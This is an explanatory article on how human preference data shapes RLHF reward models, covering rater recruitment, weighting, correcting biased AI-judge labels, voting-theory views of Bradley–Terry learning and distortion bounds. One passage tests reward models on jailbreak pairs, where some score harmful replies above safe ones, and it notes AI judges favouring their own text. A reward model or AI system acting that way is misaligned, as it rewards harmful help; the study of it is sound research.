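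The recruiting firm may affect how strongly raters state their preferences. Scale AI's raters tended to declare one response clearly better, while Translated's more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, but the multilingual questions may also have been easier.

Academic researchers have tried to recruit more widely. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. Participants first completed a survey about themselves, so researchers can link each rating to a detailed profile. All of them came from the crowdwork platform Prolific. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that reused the data, the team recruited 300 people in the UK and 300 in the US, using quotas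 for age, gender and ethnicity to match census figures. Elsewhere, they recruited separately in 33 countries so that those with many active workers wouldn't crowd out the others.

Even so, the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English. By the end, the two census-matched samples had drifted from the census figures, and Kirk and colleagues could only partly correct the mismatch. Only 10% of participants said they weren't familiar with language models at all, although the study took place in late 2023. A paid task that involves chatting with a language model for about 70 minutes is unlikely to attract many people who dislike the idea.

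For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) had the polling firm YouGov recruit 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to match each country's population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. They then released Community Alignment, a preference dataset of 233,319 comparisons by raters in the same five countries, balanced on age, gender and ethnicity.

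This is a large improvement on hiring whoever is available, but a sample that matches the population's traits may not match its opinions. YouGov also ran the election survey that Meng analysed. It invited a sample chosen to resemble American adults, made up mostly of people who had volunteered for online panels, and the unweighted answers still had the correlation of −0.005.

Volunteers may also differ from recruited raters. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare models for their own interest. Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to Chatbot Arena's data and to data from their own PRISM study. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse among the PRISM participants than among Arena's visitors, while some open models, such as Zephyr-7B, did significantly better. The differences may come from the people or from their conversations, because Arena's visitors often ask for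 help with code and other tasks, whereas the PRISM study encouraged participants to discuss values and controversies.

### Do demographics predict preferences?

When a sample contains two groups in the wrong proportions, the error in the average is

(share of the sample − share of the population) × (difference in preference between the groups)

For the frequent and occasional users of the invented service, the error is 0.5 × 35, or 17.5 points. If men and women differed by only 4 points on the same question, an equally unbalanced mix of the two would cause an error of 2 points.

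So it matters how strongly traits such as age, gender and nationality predict what people want from an AI system. Some evidence that they do comes from Sap and others, who found that raters' political views and attitudes to race affected which posts they judged toxic.

In PRISM's chatbot rankings, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among American participants than overall, Llama-7B was seven places lower among participants in Asia, and Mistral-7B was seven places higher among those in Africa. But these are the largest shifts among many comparisons, and rankings from small groups are unstable. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random from the whole dataset, about ten models came first fairly equally often, through chance alone.

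They also tested what happens when one group chooses for another. They drew 100 people at random from the American sample, selected the model those people rated highest on average, and measured how much a wider population liked it. They repeated this with 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over. Models chosen by men tended to suit the full sample less well than models chosen by a representative group. Models chosen by white participants tended to suit the full sample better than those chosen by a representative group but left non-white participants worse off, so a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have concluded that excluding non-white participants was an improvement.

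Other findings suggest that demographics capture only a small part of the variation. Kirk and colleagues found that people of very different backgrounds asked nearly identical questions, including "Does God exist?", but individuals still disagreed about the answers. Among Americans, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting a participant's highest rating when it appeared beside three others.

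Zhang and colleagues found that preferences varied widely within countries. Participants chose among responses written to express different values, such as religious or secular ones. In all five countries, substantial numbers of people leaned in each direction, so nationality doesn't reliably predict which way a person leans. Some of this spread is probably noise, because each person saw only 20 prompts, and not all of them concerned the values in question. Someone who chose at random could also have gotten a distinctive score.

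Demographics can also affect the data by shaping what people ask about. In PRISM, older participants talked more about elections and travel, and people in every other region asked less about abortion than Americans did. About 11% of the links between identity and topic that Kirk and colleagues tested were statistically significant, compared with the 1% or so expected by chance. A reward model trained mostly on young people's conversations would therefore have less evidence about the subjects that interest older people, even if both groups liked the same answers.

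This suggests that quotas for age, gender and ethnicity are worth having but won't make a sample representative by themselves. How often people use the system, what they use it for and how they feel about AI may matter more, and a census doesn't record these things.

### How weighting works

When some groups are too large in the sample, a developer can count their members less. The standard method, *post-stratification*, gives each rater the weight

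weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the sample

Suppose 1,000 people rate answers A and B, and 800 of them are frequent users, who make up 30% of the population. Each frequent user gets a weight of 0.30/0.80, or 0.375. Each occasional user gets 0.70/0.20, or 3.5. If 70% of the frequent and 35% of the occasional users prefer A, then

unweighted share = 0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 35% = 63%

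weighted share = 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 35% = 45.5%

To use the weights in RLHF, the developer multiplies the loss on each comparison by the rater's weight. The best-fitting scores for this pair then rank B above A, rather than below.

The price is a noisier estimate, because 200 people now determine 70% of the result. A common measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted people who would give about the same precision:

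effective sample size = n / (1 + CV²)

CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean. Here it is 1.25, so 1,000 raters give as much precision as 1,000/2.56, or about 390, equally weighted raters. The 95% margin of error widens from 3 points to about 5. Weighting is still worthwhile here because it removes an error of 17.5 points, but it wouldn't be if the two groups had nearly the same preferences.

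Meng's formula makes the trade explicit. With weights, the error becomes

error = ρ_w × √((1 − f + CV²)/f) × σ

where ρ_w is the correlation that remains between opinion and a person's weight in the data (zero for people outside it). When f is small, the weights in the example make the square root 1.6 times as large. They therefore reduce the error only if they cut the correlation by more than about 38%.

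### When weighting fails

Weighting works only if, within each group, the people who respond have the same preferences, on average, as those who don't. The 200 occasional users who responded have to represent all the other occasional users. Statisticians call data *missing not at random* when the chance of recording a value depends on the value itself, even among people who look alike in the records. Weights based on those records can't correct the bias this causes.

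Weighting can even make the estimate worse. Suppose A has annoyed most of the occasional users who respond, so that only 10% of them prefer A, compared with 35% of all occasional users. The unweighted share preferring A is then 58%, 12.5 points too high, while the weighted share is 28%, 17.5 points too low. The sample had two errors that partly cancelled out, and weighting removed one but amplified the other.

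A developer can't detect this in the weighted data, because the data will match the population on the traits used for weighting. Using more traits makes the assumption more plausible, because people who share several traits are more alike, but the groups soon become too small. Six age bands, two sexes, four levels of education and five regions make 240 groups, so 1,000 raters would average about four per group. Some groups will be empty, and no weight can make up for a group with nobody in it. For example, PRISM can't represent people who speak no English, however much weight the other participants receive.

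To weight responses, developers also need to know the traits of both the raters and the population. Census offices publish figures on age and education, but not on how people feel about chatbots. Raters may misreport their traits, especially when only some answers qualify them for paid work. Preference datasets usually contain no information about raters that developers could use for weighting.

Meng doubts that weights can ever make a large, self-selected dataset as good as a random sample of the same size. In a random sample from a population of a billion, the correlation is typically around 0.00003. Weights that a developer has to estimate will almost never make it that small. Meng quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman's remark that "survey weighting is a mess". Still, a developer doesn't need the precision of a million random ratings. Reducing an error from 8 points to 2 would be useful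 even if the million ratings were then only as accurate as about 600 random ones.

### A test of weighting on simulated raters

Correcting the average in a survey doesn't guarantee that a model will learn it. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether weighting carries over to a trained model. Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) copies the labels of underrepresented raters until the groups have the right proportions, and leaves the training procedure unchanged.

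The experiment used 3,000 real tweets that many people had already labelled as offensive or not. For each tweet, the researchers took the share of 12 people who had called it offensive, and invented a population with two equally large groups around that share. Type A people were less likely to call the tweet offensive, and type B people more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. The researchers then simulated labels for four training sets:

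| Training set | Labels per tweet from type A | Labels per tweet from type B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced | 6 | 3 |
| More unbalanced | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

In the unbalanced set, type A people supply two thirds of the labels but make up half the population, so their weight is 0.75, while type B's is 1.5. Multiplying both weights by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so PAIR makes one extra copy of each type B label.

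The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each set to classify tweets. They measured *calibration* as the average gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet is offensive and the share of the original raters who called it offensive. Models trained on the unbalanced sets had larger gaps, which grew as the difference between the two types increased. The gap for the adjusted set stayed close to that for the representative set at every level of difference.

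The four sets hardly differed in F1 score, a standard measure of yes-or-no accuracy. If the true share of "offensive" ratings is 80% and a model predicts 65%, its label is still "offensive", so the F1 score doesn't change. Developers who check a reward model only by how often it picks the preferred response could miss a bias for the same reason. The size of the gap between the responses' rewards also matters in RLHF, because the optimiser weighs it against the penalty for straying from the starting model.

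PAIR did not improve calibration for hate speech, a rarer label, when the researchers tested all the tweets. They attribute the result to this rarity and to the design of the simulation. Most tweets had almost no hate-speech labels to begin with, so type A people could not apply the label much less often, but type B people could apply it more often. This raised the total number of hate-speech labels in the balanced sets above the original raters' total, which was the benchmark. When the researchers looked only at tweets that 40% to 60% of the original raters had called hateful, PAIR helped with hate speech too.

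The experiment's conditions favored weighting. The simulated raters differed only by type, and the missing type B labels were missing at random, so the central assumption held by construction. The imbalance was also mild. Nine labels with weights of 1 and 2 had an effective sample size of eight, a much smaller loss than in the example of the 1,000 raters. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge that with real raters it is hard to know which traits affect the labels. Their results show that a classifier can learn a population's views from reweighted labels if the weights are right. The experiment didn't test reward models or chatbots.

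### Using a few human labels to correct many AI labels

An AI judge costs far less than human raters, but it has biases, such as favoring longer answers or whichever answer comes first. Weighting can't correct these biases if every label comes from the same judge. If people label a small part of the data, however, the developer can estimate the judge's average error and subtract it.

Suppose an AI judge compares 100,000 pairs of responses and prefers the longer one in 70% of them. People then label 1,000 pairs drawn at random from the same collection. They prefer the longer response in 60% of these, while the AI judge prefers it in 71%. The judge is therefore 11 points too fond of length, and the corrected estimate is

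70% − (71% − 60%) = 59%

The correction is unbiased even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes it noisy. If the judge and the people agree on 85% of the pairs, the corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 1,700 human labels. If they agree on fewer than about 75%, the developer would get a more precise estimate from the 1,000 human labels alone. More refined versions avoid this loss of precision by relying less on a judge that predicts human answers badly.

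Survey statisticians have used estimators of this kind since the 1970s. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the idea to direct preference optimisation. Their main method starts with the ordinary training loss on the AI-labelled pairs. On the pairs with human labels, it calculates the loss twice, once with the AI's label and once with the person's, and subtracts the average difference:

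corrected loss = loss on AI-labelled pairs − average of w × (loss with AI label − loss with human label)

The factor w is needed when people and the AI judged responses from different sources, as often happens with public datasets. It gives a human-labelled pair more weight if the model that wrote the AI-labelled responses was likely to produce that pair. This requires *overlap*, meaning that any pair that model might write must have some chance of appearing in the human data. The method also assumes that the prompts in both sets come from the same distribution.

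Xia and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one available. The part of the bound that comes from the human-labelled data shrinks as people label more pairs and as the AI judge's labels match theirs more often, so a better judge reduces the number of human labels needed.

They tested the method on three tasks, building a different bias into the AI judge for each. When the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, the judge favoured the first response in close cases. For summaries it favoured longer ones, and for dialogue it favoured text that resembled its own. The judges agreed with the target labels on only 63% to 67% of pairs. One fifth of the training pairs had target labels. The win rates below are against the starting model's text for film reviews and against existing reference responses for the other two tasks.

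| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | Target labels throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed a little over half of the gap for film reviews and about a third for the other two tasks. It also helped with summaries when only 5% of the pairs had target labels, raising the win rate from 67.1% to 69.5%. The ranking of the three policies stayed the same when a GPT-6 model that had played no part in training judged the results. For dialogue, however, the margins of error in the first two columns overlap, and these margins don't include the variation from retraining the policies.

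A second method, which estimates preference probabilities without the Bradley–Terry model, gave mixed results. When 30% of the pairs had target labels, its summaries won 63.5% of the GPT-6 judge's comparisons, while those from the uncorrected version won 68.8%. A variant with an extra term for the target labels did much better, but Xia and colleagues point out that this term also weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, which could explain some of the gain.

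In these experiments, models rather than people supplied the new target labels. A sentiment model labelled the film reviews, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 stood in for human raters on the other tasks. The main comparison doesn't include a policy trained only on the fifth of the data with target labels, so it can't show how much the biased labels added. The results support the narrower conclusion that the correction moves a policy toward whoever supplied the target labels.

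If those labels come from 1,000 workers on one platform, the corrected policy will follow the preferences of that platform's workers, and the 100,000 AI labels will make the result look more reliable than it is. But because the method needs few human labels, a developer could choose the people more carefully. The money for 100,000 crowdworker judgements might instead pay for a random sample of users, repeated invitations to those who don't reply, and interviews in languages the platform doesn't cover. Some people would still refuse, and the developer would have to make assumptions about their preferences.

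## What does a reward model learn from people who disagree?

Raters who perfectly represent the target population and answer honestly can still want different things. Standard RLHF pools their comparisons and gives each response a single score, so some rule has to combine their conflicting choices. Developers who use the Bradley–Terry loss have picked such a rule, whether or not they meant to.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. The rater's identity is the obvious example. Others are the instructions the rater was following, a lapse of attention, and facts that the rater knew but the model didn't, such as the date. If a student mentions in the prompt that her family has little money, her income isn't hidden,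 because the reward model can use it. If she doesn't mention it, it is. (Hidden context can also influence which prompts people write, which causes the separate problem of confounding.)

### Pooled comparisons add up to a Borda count

The *Borda count* is a voting rule that, applied here, scores each response by the share of raters who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry learning ranks responses by Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally likely to appear, and a reward model that is free to give each response its own score.

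Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short version of the proof. For a single pair, the slope of the loss is the predicted share minus the observed share. When a response meets many others, these slopes add up, and at the best fit they sum to zero. For every response a, therefore,

average over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = average over c of the share who prefer a to c

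where c runs over all the responses, and each response counts as tying with itself. The right-hand side is the Borda count of a. The left-hand side is f(r(a)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(c)). This function is the same for every response, and it always rises with t, so the response with the higher Borda count must also have the higher score.

The equation is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who derived it in 1929 to rank the players in a tournament.

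The best fit matches each response's average and can still get individual pairs wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses, where *utility* is a number for how good a response is for a person:

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
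| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

A has the highest average utility, and 60% of people choose it over B and 60% over C. But 90% choose B over C, which raises B's Borda count above A's. The best-fitting scores put B about 0.15 above A, so the reward model predicts that 54% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% do.

Real reward models also have to score responses that nobody compared, so they can't set each response's score independently. This can break guarantees that the Borda count would otherwise provide, such as a higher score for a response that every rater prefers to another. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others about reward models that compute the score as a weighted sum of fixed features. For some populations, the best-fitting model of this kind scores a response that everybody prefers below the alternative, because the same weights also have to fit all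 the other comparisons.

### Strength of preference drops out

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college and can tell them about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users don't qualify and lose 1 unit of utility by reading about it, while the other 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant raises average utility:

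0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2

But only 20% of users prefer the response that mentions it, so the learned score gap is

ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.39

and training makes the chatbot less likely to bring it up. The gap would be the same if the low-income students gained 1,000, or 0.01. In the original story the company's customers are richer than students in general, which weighting might correct. With these numbers the 80% is the true share in the target population, and there is nothing for weighting to correct.

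If the raters had reported their utilities as numbers on a common scale, a model fitted to them by least squares would have converged on the average, +1.2. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, comparisons also rank responses by average utility if people's deviations from each response's average utility are all independent draws from one distribution, such as a normal or uniform one. This condition is plausible when people want the same thing and differ only through random errors of judgement. It fails for the grant because omitting it affects nobody, while mentioning it gives users utilities between −1 and 10.

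No algorithm can always tell from comparisons alone which response has the higher average utility. Consider two responses, A and B, and two possible populations. Everyone in both populations gets a utility of 0 from A. In the first population, half the people get 3 from B and half get −1, for an average of 1. In the second, half get 1 and half get −3, for an average of −1. In both populations, half the people prefer A and half prefer B, so an algorithm that sees only comparisons must rank the responses the same way for both, and that ranking will be wrong for one of them.

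### The case for ignoring intensity

The grant example makes the Borda count look bad because the minority's need is real. Suppose instead that 1% of users would each gain 200 if the chatbot promoted their political cause in every answer, and the other 99% would each lose 1. Average utility would rise by 1.01, nearly as much as in the grant example, but a developer would have good reason not to allow this.

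Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count equals the average of its percentiles in each person's ranking. This limits how much one person can change the count, however strongly they feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues accept that this can be an advantage, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Averaging utilities also requires a scale on which one person's 10 means the same as another's. If developers asked raters to report such numbers, raters who wanted more influence could exaggerate.

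The Borda count favours responses that most people find acceptable over responses that a narrower majority loves, as B's win over A shows. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a preference for compromise and report the classic criticism that it rewards blandness. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that the loss function, as well as deliberate safety training, can make models feel like "the safe average".

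But it doesn't remove the incentive to lie. Say 55% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, A, C. A wins 77.5% of its comparisons with the other two responses on average, and B wins 72.5%, so A comes first. Now suppose the 45% lie about a pair that doesn't include their favourite, B, by ranking C above A. A's average falls to 55% while B's stays at 72.5%, so B comes first.

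To do this deliberately, raters would need to know what opposition they faced and lie in large enough numbers. This is difficult for scattered crowdworkers but easier for an organised campaign using a public feedback button. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) describes Median-of-MLEs, a learning method proposed by Kleine Buening and others that is approximately *strategyproof*, meaning that raters can gain little by misreporting.

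### Detecting disagreement in the data

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own remedy is *distributional preference learning*. The reward model gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In the simpler version this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the loss when a rater prefers a to b is

−ln Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, called categorical, spreads probability over ten fixed score levels. The spread is meant to represent disagreement, so it needn't shrink to zero as the data grow.

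To summarise a whole dataset, they calculate the *explained variance*:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

If the text of the responses accounts for all the variation in scores, r² is 1. Hidden context makes it lower.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic released in 2022. Each item is a conversation between a person and an AI assistant, with two possible final replies and a label showing which one a rater chose. For half the comparisons, raters chose the more helpful and honest reply, and for the other half the more harmless one. When a reward model is trained on all the data, its input doesn't include which of these criteria the rater used.

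| Training data | r², normal version | r², categorical version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the combined data, as it should be if the method detects the hidden criterion. But the researchers had made the criterion harder to guess. In the original dataset, models could infer it from the prompt, because most of the helpfulness prompts were innocent and most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the human raters 63% of the time when it used the same criterion as they did. The experiment shows that the method can find a strong, planted disagreement. But in the table, an r² of 0.53 can mean one criterion or two, depending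 on the version, so a developer can't conclude much from a single value without something to compare it with.

The researchers then looked at jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. In 187 pairs of one safe and one harmful reply, they counted how often each reward model scored the harmful reply higher. The ordinary model did so for 52% of pairs when trained on helpfulness, 4% when trained on harmlessness and 25% when trained on both. The categorical model did worse, at 32%, when they used its mean scores. When they used the 1st percentile of each distribution, the rate fell to 13%. Its accuracy at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. They did not train a chatbot with these scores.

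Scoring a response by the bottom of the distribution is cautious, because it lowers the score of any response people disagree about. This works well when they disagree about a guide to cutting down stop signs. It would make things worse in the grant example, because the score would reflect only the users who lose 1 and leave out the gain of 10. The method can show that people disagree about the grant, but someone still has to find out why.

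### How much can pooling cost?

The examples so far show that pooling can choose the wrong response, but not how bad the choice can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with a ratio from voting theory:

distortion = highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

A method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all possible populations, assuming unlimited data. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half of what they could have had.

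Each person has their own utility function u, with values from 0 to 1, and follows a Bradley–Terry model, preferring response a to response b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))). The number η measures how reliably people pick what is better for them. At η = 4.6, someone choosing between the best and worst possible responses picks the best 99% of the time.

Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

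(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

which is 2.34 at η = 4.6 and close to η/2 when η is large. Their proof uses a population like the following. For 18.7% of people, response A is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. For the other 81.3%, A is worth 0 and everything else is worth 0.1. The small group chooses A over any alternative 99% of the time, and the large group, which doesn't much care, does so 38.7% of the time. Overall, every pair of responses splits 50–50. A's average utility is 0.187 and every other response's is 0.081, but nothing in the data distinguishes A from the rest. With many responses to choose from, a method can only guess, and will usually end up with less than half the achievable utility.

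The formula approaches 1 as η approaches 0. When people choose erratically, the share choosing a response rises almost linearly with the strength of their preference, so the data reflect how strong that preference is. The data lose this information if people always choose the response they like better, however slight the difference. However, a developer needs many more raters when their choices are erratic.

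RLHF has weaker guarantees than this theoretical limit. The table gives the growth for large η, with and without a cap on the KL divergence from the starting model.

| Method | Policy free to move | Policy under a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per rater | η/2 | η/2 |
| Nash learning from human feedback | η/2 | η/2 |
| RLHF | between η and η²/4 | at least exponential in η |

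The exponential loss can arise when the data contain many responses that the policy will hardly ever write. Suppose again that η = 4.6, and that C appears in nearly all the comparisons. For 96% of people, C is worth 1, A is worth 0.22 and B is worth 0. For the other 4%, B is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. A and B both nearly always lose to C, but B wins 4.9% of the time, because the 4% strongly prefer it, and A wins 4.6%, so B gets the higher score. If the starting model almost never writes C and the KL limit prevents it from learning to, training pushes the policy toward B, whose average utility is 0.04, even though A's is 0.21. At η = 10, a similar population can make the policy 500 times worse than the best one the limit allows.

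These results assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from the same source. If they are correlated, so that some responses are paired with certain others unusually often, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, whatever the value of η. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena also ranks models with a single Bradley–Terry fit and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. How much the choice of pairs matters in practice is a separate question.

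### Choosing by contest instead of by score

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and others introduced, does away with the single score. It uses a model of pairwise preferences as the payoff in a game between two policies. Each policy writes a response, and the one whose response a random rater would prefer wins. Training looks for the policy π that does best against its toughest opponent π′:

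maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π's response beats π′'s response)

Since both players have the same options, a policy that solves this game wins at least half the time, on average, against any other policy. Developers approximate such a policy by training one against versions of itself.

If one response beats every other by a majority, Nash learning without a KL limit always gives that response. In the three-response example this is A, which also has the highest average utility. Sometimes no response beats all the others. Suppose a third of raters rank three responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score, which hides the cycle. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) calls the model's inability to represent such preferences a critical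 limitation of RLHF. Nash learning gives each of the three responses a third of the time.

The Nash policy has a better guarantee because it at least ties in votes with every possible opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. Two policies that tie in votes can still differ in average utility by up to the factor in Gölz and colleagues' formula, so that factor is the most people can lose. With a Borda count, the winner and the best response may get their rankings from contests with other responses rather than with each other, so the proof has to apply the factor twice.

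But Nash learning still depends on how many people prefer each response. When there are only two responses, as in the grant example, it favors the one that 80% prefer, just as RLHF does. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists Nash learning among several methods that make the voting rule more explicit, and adds that some of the links to voting theory are still at the preprint stage rather than settled practice.

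### From the worst case to the usual case

A worst-case bound proves that bad populations exist but doesn't estimate how common they are. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, studies RLHF with capped rewards and traces the exponential loss to a mismatch that developers can partly control, between the responses in the data and those the starting model writes. In a representative case, distortion grows roughly as η × B, where B is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between a response's frequency in the data and its frequency in the starting model's output. If that ratio is 1,000, B is about 7. If the two sources match, RLHF comes within a constant factor of the best possible guarantee. Developers who collect comparisons of their current model's own responses are close to this case, while those who reuse an old public dataset may be far from it.

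The ratio also depends on where zero falls on the utility scale. If every response were worth one point more to everybody, people would make the same choices, but 0.187 and 0.081 would become 1.187 and 1.081, and the distortion would fall from 2.3 to 1.1. How bad a distortion of 2.3 is therefore depends on what a utility of zero means for the people concerned.

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) measures distortion using 3,369 people's real ratings of four coffees. It simulates one comparison per person and trains policies to decide how often to serve each coffee. The simulated people always choose the coffee they rated higher, so η is infinite and the theory gives no guarantee. The paper compares results for six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. For whichever group fares worst, Nash learning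 has an average distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.08 for a policy that can serve different groups differently.

These figures are far below the worst case, though the test was mild, with only four options and a KL limit that kept every policy near an equal mix of them. Serving the four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12. Training on the whole population raised average utility but left the worst-off group further behind than no training would have. The study didn't include RLHF.

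Developers could also lower the theoretical limit by collecting slightly more data from each rater. In the population where every pair splits 50–50, two answers from the same person would reveal the small group that loves A. Of the people who choose A over B, 61% would also choose A over C, whereas no other response shows such a pattern against the rest. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the types of people in the population, and that asking raters for the best of three responses can do much the same. Response times may also help, since how long someone takes to choose can indicate how strongly they feel. To use these methods, developers would have to record which answers came from the same person, or how long each answer took, which standard training data leave out.

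## Does it matter which responses people judge, and which they skip?

Even a perfectly representative group of raters can judge only the responses they are shown. Ordinary users see far more responses than any hired rater, but give no feedback on most of them. Both gaps in the data can change what a reward model learns, no matter how many people take part.

### How the mix of pairs changes the ranking

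Suppose 45% of the population rank three responses in the order a, b, c, from best to worst; 30% rank them b, c, a; 15% rank them b, a, c; and 10% rank them c, a, b. Then a majority prefers a to each of the other responses, with 55% preferring it to b and 60% preferring it to c, while 90% prefer b to c.

If raters see all three pairs equally often, the reward model nevertheless ranks b first. On average, b wins 67.5% of its comparisons and a wins 57.5%, and Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by this average, called the Borda count. But if raters never compare b with c, the reward model ranks a first. The people and their preferences are the same in both cases, and both results assume unlimited data.

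| Preference | True share | Predicted, all pairs equally often | Predicted, b and c never compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 55% | 43% | 55% |
| a over c | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| b over c | 90% | 78% | 55% |

No set of scores can match all three shares, because the gap between a and c must equal the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c. The log-odds in the first and third rows are 0.20 and 2.20, so the gap between a and c would have to be 2.40. That would mean 92% of people prefer a to c, but only 60% do. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves the general rule that one score per response can fit the data exactly only if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. Here the log-odds around the loop from a to b to c and back to a sum to 1.99. If nobody compares b and c, there is no loop, and the scores can fit the two remaining shares perfectly.

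When an exact fit is impossible, the mix of pairs decides the compromise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the Bradley–Terry loss is, up to constants, an average penalty over the pairs in the data, in which each pair counts as often as it appears. For a pair with true share p and predicted share q, the penalty is

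p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The scores in the last column of the table would have a penalty of 0.29 on the pair b and c, and none on the others. The scores in the middle column are wrong by 12 points on every pair, but their penalties add up to only 0.12, so their total penalty is lower when all pairs count equally. If people never compare b and c, the scores in the last column have no penalty. When the other two pairs are equally common, b scores higher than a if more than one comparison in eleven is between b and c.

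Developers rarely choose that fraction on purpose. It depends on which models wrote the responses and on any later filtering. For instance, dropping comparisons on which raters disagree removes contested pairs like a and b more often than lopsided ones like b and c. The exponential losses that Gölz and colleagues proved for RLHF also arise because the fit is poor on a pair that raters rarely compared.

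Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. Pukdee and colleagues simulated some preferences that no set of scores could fit and others that a set of scores could. After 131,072 comparisons, the predicted shares were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points in the first case and 2.8 in the second. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a constructed population in which raising one response's share of the sampled responses from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with infinite data. This small change is enough because those two are almost tied, at 49.8% to 50.2%.

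The same error can occur even when raters share the same preferences. In one of Xing's examples, everyone would rank A above B and B above C after careful thought, but the difference between B and C is much easier to notice than the others. People therefore choose A over B and A over C only about 60% of the time, while they choose B over C 88% of the time. These shares are close to those in the table, and with equal sampling the reward model again ranks B, the second-best response, first.

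The choice of which responses to compare can also matter when the policy is limited. In a small test in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025), direct preference optimisation trains a policy with one adjustable number and three possible responses. With ten comparisons of each pair, the trained policy gives the best response 48% of the time. With fifty comparisons between the two worse responses and five for each of the other two pairs, it gives the best response 21% of the time, less often than either of the others.

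### Copies of the same response

Near-duplicates also change the mix. Suppose the data contain several versions of b that differ by a word or two, so that people split evenly between them. Most of each version's comparisons are then against its own copies, and it wins half of those, while a still beats each version 55% to 45%. With six versions of b and every pair equally common, a wins 55.7% of its comparisons and each b wins 55.0%, so a ranks first. A developer could lower b's rank just by letting a model generate it too often.

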